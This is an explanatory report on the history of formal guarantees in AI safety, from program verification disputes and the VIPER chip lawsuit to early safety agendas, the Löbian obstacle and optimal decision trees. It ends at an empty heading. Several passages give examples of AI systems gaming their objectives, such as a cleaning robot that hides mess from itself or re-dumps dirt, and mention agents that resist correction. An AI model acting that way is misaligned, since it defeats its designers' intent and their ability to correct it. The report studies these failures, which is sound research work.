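# How operations research, mathematics and theoretical computer science brought provable guarantees into AI safety

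## Proof and testing as two kinds of evidence about AI systems

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or aims their makers did not intend. Most of the field's evidence comes from experiments on trained models. Since about 2015, researchers with backgrounds in operations research, applied mathematics, theoretical computer science and formal verification have added mathematical proofs. For example, they have tried to prove whether any small change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Such a proof covers every possible small change, while an experimenter would test some thousands of them.

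From here on, a guarantee means a proved statement that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Guarantee research is work whose main product is a theorem, certificate or proved bound about an AI system. Empirical safety research is work whose main product is an experiment, test or measured intervention on a trained model. The distinction is between methods, and many people use both, often in the same paper.

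### What a guarantee consists of

Every guarantee needs a model of the system (a mathematical description of how it behaves), a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) and a proof that any system that fits the model meets the specification.

In a simple model, a water tank holds 100 litres, a pump adds at most 2 litres a minute, and a controller checks the level at the start of each minute and runs the pump only if the level is below 90. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The proof assumes that the level starts a minute at 92 litres or less. If it is below 90, the pump can raise it to just under 92. If it is 90 or more, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. The level therefore ends the minute at 92 or less, and the same argument applies to every later minute, however long the tank runs. The proof does not cover a broken sensor, which is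 outside the model, or a tank that runs dry, which the specification leaves out.

Programmers have been proving programs correct almost since there were computers. According to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct by the same method, which Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

Guarantees differ in strength. An exact guarantee gives the true answer, such as the best possible score or whether any permitted input breaks the specification. A worst-case bound gives a limit that no case exceeds, though the actual worst case may be well within it. The tank argument gives a worst-case bound, since the level may never pass 91 in practice.

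Some guarantees hold only with high probability. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) discusses Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which gives up certainty for speed. Each round uses a number picked at random, and a composite number passes a round with probability at most one in four. The chance that a composite passes twenty rounds is therefore below one in a trillion. Because the randomness comes from the test's own picks, this bound holds for every composite number, including one that an opponent has chosen to make the test fail.

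Cryptographers' proofs often depend on a hardness assumption, the belief that no fast method exists for some computation. Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone who could read its messages efficiently could also factor large numbers efficiently. The scheme therefore resists eavesdroppers as long as factoring is hard, but the proof doesn't establish that factoring is hard.

Impossibility results show that no method can do a certain job. De Millo and colleagues cite Albert Meyer's work on deciding whether logical formulas are true. Even for a simple class of formulas at most a thousand bits long, a computer that could decide every case would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. Such a result rules out a method that handles every case, but many individual cases may still be easy, a point that advocates of impossibility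 arguments sometimes omit.

### What testing can establish

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 tests, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if a tester sees no failures in 1,000 tests, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in 1,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.47%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

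The arithmetic holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one in a million test inputs, a thousand tests have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. But a user who knows the phrase can trigger the failure every time. The arithmetic also requires the tests to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of one test than to that of a thousand.

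At a NATO conference in Rome in 1969, Edsger Dijkstra, a leader of the movement to make programming mathematical, remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hamilton (2002), in *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing*, traces the remark to its source. McCarthy (1985) went further and wanted programmers to debug proofs instead of programs, because a proof can be finished, while no feasible number of correct runs can establish that a program is correct.

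Testing, however, has the advantage of running the real system, including anything the formal model omits, and the tester needs only to recognise a failure when one occurs. De Millo and colleagues give the example of SYNCHEM, a program for synthesizing organic chemicals. It works if it synthesizes the chemical, but they say nobody knows how to begin stating that standard formally. The sampling bound also makes the contrast between proof and testing a little less sharp, because it is itself a theorem. If a system passes every test under known sampling conditions, the bound gives a high-probability guarantee about inputs from that source.

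### How optimization proves that an answer is best

Operations researchers use mixed-integer optimization to get exact guarantees for problems too large to check case by case. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as finding the best solution to a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others need not be. The whole-number variables make such problems hard, but they are also useful because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can represent a yes-or-no choice.

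Suppose an agency can fund any of three projects, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 5, 4 and 3 and costing 2, 3 and 1, with a budget of 5. It wants to

maximise 5*a* + 4*b* + 3*c*, subject to 2*a* + 3*b* + *c* ≤ 5, with each variable 0 or 1.

Dropping the whole-number requirement, so that the agency may fund part of a project, gives an easier problem called a relaxation. The best plan is now to fund *a* and *c* in full, at a cost of 3, and to spend the remaining 2 on two thirds of *b*. Its value is 5 + 3 + 8/3, or about 10.67. Every whole-number plan is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so none can be worth more than 10.67. Rounding *b* down to 0 gives a plan worth 8, and rounding it up exceeds the budget, so rounding does not show which whole-number plan is best.

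The next step is to branch, which means splitting the problem on the variable that came out fractional, *b*. If *b* = 0, the agency can afford both other projects and gets 8. If *b* = 1, it has 2 left to spend, and the relaxation puts that into all of *c* and half of *a*, for a value of 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. Every plan has a whole-number value, so no plan with *b* = 1 can be worth more than 9. The plan *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 costs exactly 5 and is worth 9. It is optimal, because plans with *b* = 0 are worth at most 8.

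A reader can check the figure of 9.5 without solving anything. With *b* = 1, the budget requires 2*a* + *c* ≤ 2. The value of the other two projects, 5*a* + 3*c*, equals 2.5 × (2*a* + *c*) + 0.5*c*. Since *c* ≤ 1, this is at most 5 + 0.5, and adding the 4 for project *b* gives 9.5. The multiplier 2.5 is a small certificate, an object that lets others check a guarantee without repeating the search for it.

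One could try all eight combinations of three projects, but sixty projects have about a billion billion, so the procedure is useful only if the bounds let the solver discard large groups of them unexamined. Justin and colleagues report that the strength of the relaxation, meaning how closely it approximates the original problem, often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does. A solver that runs out of time can still prove how close its best plan is to the optimum. If it had stopped after the first relaxation with the plan worth 9, it would have proved that plan to be within 1.67 of the best. Proofs about neural networks use the same method, with yes-or-no variables that represent which units are active.

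### What four fields count as a result

In operations research, the mathematical study of decisions under constraints, a result typically consists of a formulation of a decision problem that a solver can handle, a solution, and a proved limit on how far that solution falls short of the best. Running time on problems of realistic size matters a great deal. Justin and colleagues note that current solvers usually find good solutions within seconds. Proving that no better solution exists can take much longer, and researchers in the field accept a proved limit on the shortfall when they cannot get the optimum.

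Applied mathematicians describe a process in equations and then prove that a solution exists, that a computation approaches it, and that the error stays below a certain size. They care whether a problem is well posed, so that a slight change in the data causes only a slight change in the answer. They also have to consider whether the equations fit the process, and proof does not always decide between candidates. *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, recounts how a committee spent from 1977 to 1985 agreeing on a standard for computer arithmetic. The dispute was over how to treat numbers too small to represent. Under one scheme, subtracting *X* from *Y* and adding it back could return *X* instead of *Y*. Under the other, multiplication could lose most of its accurate digits. Neither side could prove its scheme superior, and the committee voted.

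Results in theoretical computer science cover all inputs, and often all possible algorithms. A result may be a method with a proved limit on its running time, a proof that no method can do better, or a reduction, which shows that solving one problem quickly would mean solving another quickly. None of these requires running a program. However, a method with an excellent theoretical bound may be useless at the sizes people meet in practice. Useful methods may also lack a proof. De Millo and colleagues mention Reverse Cuthill-McKee, which programmers knew from trials and production use to be far better than the plain Cuthill-McKee algorithm years before anyone proved it.

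Specialists in formal verification want a proof that one particular program or chip meets its specification, in steps so small that a machine can check each against fixed rules of logic. Such proofs are long. MacKenzie reports on VIPER, a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill. Its lead designer, John Cullyer, took three weeks to prove on paper that the chip's two most abstract descriptions matched. Avra Cohn at Cambridge took six months to turn that argument into a machine-checked proof of more than a million inferences.

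### The dispute over proving programs correct

Computer scientists argued about proofs for ordinary programs before researchers argued about proofs for AI, and many of the arguments are the same. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, held that one can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes this passage as the start of the trouble.

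De Millo and colleagues argued against this in 1979. They claimed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, referees have read it, and others have reworked and used it, rather than because a chain of formal logic leads to it. Errors survive even this scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before its flaw was found. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group reached it independently. A program's verification never gets such scrutiny, they wrote, because it runs to dozens of tedious pages that nobody will ever read.

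They also objected that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be made without a proof. Real specifications are long, peculiar and unstable. For example, the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. They did not accept that proofs of small algorithms would add up to a proof of a large system, since changing one line can break a program and leaves its old proof worthless. Finally, they feared overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs were not supposed to have any.

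The paper delighted some practitioners. Pomerantz (1979), in a *Letter to the Editor*, thanked the journal for the first article he had enjoyed since joining its parent society in 1973, and for explaining why he did not need to look out for formal proofs. MacKenzie records that Dijkstra called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Dijkstra did concede that long formal proofs are unconvincing, and he wanted short ones that people could understand. Lamport, in a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), granted that the paper made some excellent observations. But he complained that it offered a choice between sensible engineering that ignored verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

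The argument from unreadability has held up least well. It assumes that people can believe a proof only if someone reads all of it, but a proof checker can be a short program, and people can inspect the checker instead. De Millo and colleagues ruled out automatic verification partly because of Meyer's lower bound, but that bound applies to procedures that decide every formula of a given kind and does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. Their forecast that the machine's message would never read "VERIFIED" was wrong. Their objection about specifications still stands, because a faster checker does not show that the formal statement is the one people wanted. When De Millo and Lipton revisited the paper at an online event in 2021, Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) reported that its points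 had survived. It also reported that the two speakers and the moderator all agreed, so the event is weak evidence that the points hold up.

The philosopher James Fetzer thought the 1979 paper had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures and open to deductive proof, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. Knowledge of physical machines comes from experience and is therefore uncertain, so he concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

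Ten researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied in the same journal with *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that no one in the field claimed absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare had claimed just that. The editor, Peter Denning, published both and noted that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed Fetzer's manuscript through four rounds of revision.

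The logician Barwise saw that the calmer defenders of verification had changed their position without saying so. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young described verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions and does not claim mathematical certainty. Barwise thought they gave up too much. Engineers apply theorems to bridges, he argued, although nobody can prove that a bridge matches its equations, and their confidence comes from experience of how accurate the equations have been. Computers are if anything an easy case, because people built them and know how they work. He warned against the Fallacy of Identification, his name for treating a mathematical model as though it were the thing it describes. On this view, Fetzer was right that no proof covers the machine itself but wrong to infer much from that. How far to trust a proof depends on how good the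 model is, which has to be judged from evidence.

A dispute over what had been proved about the VIPER chip led to a lawsuit. Its designers described the chip at four levels, from an abstract specification down to logic gates, and set out to prove that each level matched the one above. The Ministry of Defence licensed the technology to firms before all the proofs were finished, and the technical press reported that the chip had been mathematically proved free of design faults. Cohn objected, pointing out that her proofs could not show that the top-level specification matched what the designers had in mind, or that the silicon matched the gate-level description. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who assessed the chip for NASA, then found that only her link between the top two levels was a formal proof. They judged that the rest had been "intensively simulated and informally checked". Charter Technologies,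 a small company that had bought a licence, sued the ministry in 1991, although nobody had found a bug in the chip. It alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, but went into liquidation before the case reached court.

MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to rule on what a mathematical proof is, and the lawsuit nearly led to such a ruling. Martyn Thomas, a software executive, defended VIPER by arguing that if only machine-checked derivations count as proofs, then most of mathematics is unproven. His argument was close to the 1979 paper's account of mathematics. The ministry took the opposite view. In its 1991 standard for safety-critical software, it preferred "formal proof", in which each line follows from earlier ones by rules of logic, to "rigorous argument" of the kind that appears in scientific journals. MacKenzie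 (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, suggests that formal proof draws its authority from logic as a discipline and rigorous argument from mathematics.

He expanded this into a history, *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), in which he argued that two ideals of proof now coexist, the one human mathematicians practise and the formal, mechanized one, and that neither removes the need to trust human judgement. Reviewers disagreed about which part of the old quarrel mattered. Clayton, in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, found that the 1979 paper "still rings true" to a working programmer and had little patience for Fetzer's. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist (2002), thought that mundane obstacles stopped most software proofs long before philosophical objections became relevant. For example, an instruction that sets *x* to *y* + 1 may also change *y* if both names refer to the same place in memory,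 and a proof has to account for every such possibility.

Mathematicians have since faced the same problem. Avigad's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* describes how Thomas Hales submitted a proof that relied on a large body of computer code, which the referees did not have the resources to review and vouch for. In response, Hales started a project to produce a formal proof, in which a computer would check every calculation and inference.

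## The first safety agendas, 2014–2017

Between December 2014 and July 2016, four groups of researchers proposed research agendas for AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed to work mainly in logic and decision theory. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, treated proof as one task among several. Three engineers at UC Berkeley and Stanford wanted to extend formal verification to systems that learn. Six machine-learning researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley called for experiments.

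### The 2015 priorities and the first grants

FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research soon afterwards, and FLI issued a call for proposals with a document on research priorities, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity means ensuring that a system with those properties doesn't also do things nobody wanted. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

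Russell and colleagues wrote that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be true and the system still unsafe, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy ψ by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about the state of the floor. Like De Millo and colleagues in 1979, Russell and colleagues held that nobody can prove a requirement is the right one, but they still wanted more verification.

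They took encouragement from seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. But unlike the machine a kernel runs on, which its designers know completely, a robot's surroundings are only partly known. In such cases they thought it might be practical to prove that the system acts correctly given the information it has. Proof is harder still for systems that learn. The guarantees available for learned behaviour were bounds of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of cases". Most of these bounds applied to independent examples from a single source, and making ε and δ small enough to be useful took a prohibitive number of examples.

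FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises 32 research projects, a policy centre and four grants for conferences or education. Only about five of the 32 research projects were mainly about proof or formal reasoning. André Platzer had used the verification tool KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and wanted to reduce the effort such an analysis takes. Alex Aiken proposed software that would write programs for updating beliefs based on evidence, each with a formal proof that it obeys the laws of probability. Stefano Ermon wanted probabilistic reasoning to come with certificates of accuracy.

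A few other projects borrowed from mathematical fields without aiming at verification. Brian Ziebart sought predictions that do best against the worst data still consistent with past observations. Operations researchers reason the same way in robust optimization, where they choose the decision that does best against the worst case in a defined set. Bart Selman planned to use computational complexity theory to estimate how far machine intelligence could scale. Many more grants went to learning (Stuart Russell on inferring what people want from what they do, Thomas Dietterich on systems that detect when a situation is beyond their competence) and to law, ethics and economics.

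### How a system could trust its successor

MIRI had published its own agenda, with six supporting papers, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that no amount of testing could justify confidence in a system that reasons better than people do. One of their examples was a search program that researchers had used to design an oscillator. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant.

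Soares and Fallenstein left program verification out of their agenda because a "vibrant community" was already working on it. They wanted something closer to what Claude Shannon did for chess in 1950. Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar descriptions of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, about what would happen if a deterministic program did something other than what it will do, and about uncertain facts that follow from what it already knows. They also wanted to know how to design an agent with no incentive to resist correction.

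Another of their problems was how a system can trust a more capable successor. The parent system can't predict each of the successor's actions, because if it could, the successor would not be more capable. It must therefore establish in general that whatever the successor does will be safe. Suppose the successor acts only after proving, in a proof system *T*, that the action is safe, and the parent also reasons in *T*. To approve the successor, the parent must be able to infer "this action is safe" from "*T* proves that this action is safe" for actions it has never examined.

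Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules out that move. It states that if *T* proves □*A* → *A*, where □*A* means "*T* proves *A*", then *T* also proves *A*. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *A*.

1. If *T* proves *L*, then it proves □*L* → *A*. It also proves □*L*, because *T* can confirm that a proof it has found exists. Together these give a proof of *A*. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so *T* proves □*L* → □*A*.
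2. By assumption *T* proves □*A* → *A*, so *T* proves □*L* → *A*.
3. This last statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore proves □*L*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give a proof of *A* in *T*.

The parent can therefore trust *T* about a particular action only if *T* already proves that action safe, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If *T* contained the general rule that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including that a dangerous action is safe. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. The parent can avoid it by reasoning in a stronger system, such as *T* plus an axiom that *T* is sound. But the successor then has only *T* and must give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

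Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed partial solutions in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes two of their constructions. In both, every agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver also considers restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. These solutions existed only on paper, and proof software supported self-referential reasoning poorly, so one of the FLI grants went to Ramana Kumar to implement them.

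Critics accepted the theorem but doubted that it mattered. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent must start from assumed probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The same limit applies to any guarantee about a physical system, and the objection doesn't address how an agent should judge another agent's reasoning. Bas Steunebrink, in another project funded by the Future of Life Institute, argued that proofs rest on idealized assumptions, and that finding a self-modification that is both useful and provably safe takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. He preferred systems that make small, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports. MIRI conceded part of this. The abstract in its *New report* (2015) grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour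 entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Why learned components resist specification

Formal verification already had working tools for chips and software. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) identified five challenges in applying those tools to AI. They wrote the first version for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University and revised it in 2017. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and reports whether the property holds, usually with a counterexample if it does not. Three of the challenges concern these inputs. The other two are building search procedures powerful enough for verification and designing systems that are correct from the start.

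The property is especially hard to supply when the component has learned its task. A self-driving car, for example, has a component that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a picture contains a person, whereas an engineer can write down which outputs of a memory chip are correct for every input. The labelled pictures in the training data give the right answers for those pictures only. Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible to specify such a component when its task amounts to a version of the Turing test, in which it must match human judgement.

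They proposed to specify the whole car instead. The rule "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalize and doesn't mention the learned component. This helps because a classifier can mislabel a lamp post without breaking the rule. But the car measures distance through its sensors, so a proof can cover a pedestrian the sensors miss only if it also includes assumptions about what they detect. These assumptions move part of the difficulty from the specification into the model of the environment.

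Verifiers usually model the environment as capable of more behaviour than it can produce, which is safe but pessimistic. In rush-hour traffic, where other drivers might in principle do almost anything, this approach produces so many false alarms that it is useless. Seshia and colleagues suggested identifying the assumptions the proof depends on and having the car monitor them as it drives. If one fails, a simple backup controller with its own proof can take over. The researchers doubted that anyone could build a self-driving car that was correct by construction.

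They also used "formal verification" more broadly than many specialists do, to include simulations that search for violations of a formal property. Under this report's definitions, such a search is testing against a specification. They expected to need a lot of it, because for many realistic systems no algorithm can answer every yes-or-no question.

### Safety problems as machine-learning experiments

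*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system did something harmful and unexpected. People can therefore recognise an accident without a formal specification. The paper sorts accidents into five problems by cause and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, so that the system causes damage as a side effect (the robot knocks over a vase) or earns its reward without doing the job (it closes its eyes so as to see no mess). The right objective may be impractical to check often (the robot can't keep asking people whether they have lost anything). Or the system may do harm while trying things out (it pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket) or meet conditions unlike those in its training (it uses factory-strength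 chemicals in an office).

The vase example shows why this format was easier to take up. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can penalize broken vases, but there are too many other breakable things to penalize each one. A more general penalty might depend on the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state and its initial state, but the robot would then resist every change, including changes that people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying something heavy. A third option penalizes the amount of information that the robot's actions could transmit to its future surroundings. This doesn't measure the size of an action's effects, so a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes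 counts for only one bit.

None of these definitions works, but Amodei and colleagues described an experiment that didn't need a correct one. An agent has to move a block in a simulated room containing many vases. The layout changes at random in every episode, and the experiment tests whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without ever being told about them. Researchers could use methods they already had to compare the flawed penalties by counting broken vases, then try the penalties in richer settings. By contrast, one of Soares and Fallenstein's problems was how to assign starting probabilities to logical statements. They said it was not yet clear which properties a good answer should have, so anyone who took up the problem first had to work out what would count as progress.

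An agent that avoids breaking vases in simulation may still damage a real office. Amodei and colleagues said that later experiments would have to use real environments and test transfer to new tasks, and that no method for limiting side effects would replace extensive testing. They praised the verification of the aircraft collision-avoidance system and suggested verifying parts of an AI system, such as the code that computes its reward. But they considered formal verification often infeasible for modern machine learning, and they described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

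### Who moved between the groups, and what became of the agendas

Paul Christiano worked on three sides of this division. In 2014 he wrote with Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate. An FLI grant then supported his research on systems guided by what a human operator would have done, and *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote, credits the same grant in its acknowledgements. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author, had an FLI grant for a summer school, and FLI also funded Fallenstein's work at MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who helped write the 2015 priorities, commented on *Concrete Problems* and later led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Seshia and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* as a complement to their own paper.

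FLI's 2015 priorities were broad enough to outlast their first grants. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents many of its research directions as ways of pursuing those priorities. It also faults MIRI's agenda for not directly addressing systems that serve several parties with different interests.

Seshia's programme led to *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit for designing and analysing AI-based systems. It draws on the group's work on searching for violations and using the failures found as new training data. The five problems of *Concrete Problems* became standard vocabulary, and two of its authors, Amodei and Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases. It calls the list commonly cited but finds aspects that the framework doesn't adequately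 address.

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, and renamed the first "Agent Foundations" to distinguish the two, according to a note later added to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In January 2021 MIRI still described its work on its home page as foundational mathematical research. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research.

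Other researchers have continued the logical work. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which Fallenstein co-wrote, deals with programs that query an oracle about other programs with access to the same oracle. The oracle can stay consistent even when a program queries it about the program's own behavior and then does the opposite, because it can answer at random, with probability one half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses such oracles in a theory of how several agents learn together. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a procedure that builds such an oracle step by step, backtracking from dead ends until the oracle's answers settle. These results concern agents predicting their equals and don't remove the Löbian obstacle.

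The obstacle affects more than proof systems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements that remain consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), co-written by Christiano, suggests giving up certainty. A procedure that only estimates quantities, and revises its estimates in light of new arguments, could plausibly trust itself without contradiction, because any estimate may later turn out wrong. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to every change, an idea she thinks is now worth revisiting because of advances in verification and language models. If the proof checker stays fixed, such a program can check each proof without having to trust its successor's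 reasoning, but it can't replace the checker.

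## Operations research and interpretable models, from 2015

Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a specification for some learned components. Operations researchers and statisticians avoided this problem with a more modest specification. They restricted the model to a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree, and proved that no other model of that form scores better on the training data. Their examples came mostly from bail, credit and medicine.

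### Learning a decision tree as an optimization problem

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, for example whether a defendant is under 21 or has more than three prior arrests. Each route through the tests ends at a leaf, and every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, give a tree the score

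*R* = *ℓ* + *λH*,

where *ℓ* is the fraction of training cases it gets wrong, *H* is the number of leaves and *λ* is a penalty per leaf. Lower scores are better. With *λ* = 0.01, a 3-leaf tree with 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, and an 8-leaf tree with 10% error scores 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. The smaller tree wins because five extra leaves remove only two percentage points of error. With *λ* = 0.002 the larger tree would win, by 0.116 to 0.126. Someone has to choose *λ*, and a proof that a tree is optimal holds only for the chosen value.

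The standard methods for building decision trees, CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993), are greedy. They pick the test that helps most at the top, then the best test for each branch below it, and never go back, so they don't necessarily find the tree with the best score. Suppose that people default on a loan exactly when one of two conditions holds but not both, and that neither condition alone predicts default. Testing either condition first doesn't improve the score, so a greedy method can miss the 4-leaf tree that tests both and is always right.

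In *Optimal Classification Trees*, Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) formulated training a whole decision tree as one mixed-integer optimization problem. Whole-number variables determine which feature each node tests, and constraints send each training case down the matching branch. The user fixes the maximum depth in advance. On 53 public datasets, some with thousands of cases, their trees were on average 1–2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new data. The gain rose to 3–5 points when a single test could combine several features, but such tests make the tree harder to interpret.

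Hu and colleagues questioned these results. They wrote that example trees in the 2017 paper were "clearly suboptimal", and that they could not find out why because the code was not public. They also pointed out that CART often did better in the paper's own comparisons. The average gain could still be a point or two, but a user with a single dataset could not count on any gain.

Later formulations mostly tried to tighten the relaxation. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2025) treats each training case as one unit of flow that enters at the root and can leave only through a leaf with the correct label. Maximizing the number of correct predictions then means maximizing total flow, a problem operations researchers have studied for decades. Training was 29% faster than with the best earlier mixed-integer formulations, and accuracy on new data improved by up to 8%.

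### How a search can rule out most trees

With ten yes-or-no features, there are about 5.3 million decision trees up to three tests deep, and with twenty features there are about 941 million. Allowing a fourth level brings the count for ten features to about 56 trillion. (Hu and colleagues give a far higher figure for four levels because their formula overcounts the places where a new test can go.) Because there are so many trees, they wrote their own branch-and-bound search instead of using a general solver, and proved bounds that let it skip most of them.

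Suppose *λ* = 0.01 and the best tree so far scores 0.15. The search reaches a 4-leaf tree and keeps some of its leaves unsplit. Those leaves misclassify 10.5% of all the training cases, so every tree grown from this one has an error of at least 10.5%. It also has at least five leaves, so it scores at least 0.105 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.155. This is worse than 0.15, so the search can drop all the descendants without building them.

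Another bound uses cases with identical features but different outcomes. If two defendants have the same age and record and only one was arrested again, every tree is wrong about one of them. Together, these two bounds make finding the best tree at least a hundred times faster.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly on a laptop with a 30-minute limit. One dataset contained the records of 7,215 people whom a court tool called COMPAS had scored for their risk of being arrested again. With *λ* = 0.005, the optimal tree classified 66.9% of these records correctly. When the search used twelve features, it found the best tree in about the first 5% of its running time and spent the rest proving that no tree was better.

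The proofs also let researchers measure how far other methods fall short of the optimum, and Hu and colleagues found that those methods were often optimal or close to it. But on one artificial dataset, a rival exact method that considers only trees with every branch at full depth got 91% right, compared with 100% for the optimal sparse tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) returned to the comparison because earlier studies had disagreed. It found that optimal trees are on average smaller and more accurate than greedy ones if the user tunes settings such as the penalty. It also found that this advantage does not shrink as the data grow and that optimal trees are not more prone to fitting noise, contrary to two common suspicions.

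A certificate of optimality covers only the training data. Claims about new cases also require a statistical bound. If there are *K* possible models, and *n* training cases come independently from one population, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* no model's true error exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(*K*/*δ*)/(2*n*)). The 5.3 million trees on ten features have at most eight leaves each, and each leaf can predict either outcome, so *K* is at most about 1.4 billion. For 7,215 cases and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 4 percentage points. It grows with *K*, which is a mathematical reason to prefer small models. The bound doesn't hold if a court in another state uses the tree on a different population.

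### Risk scores with a certificate

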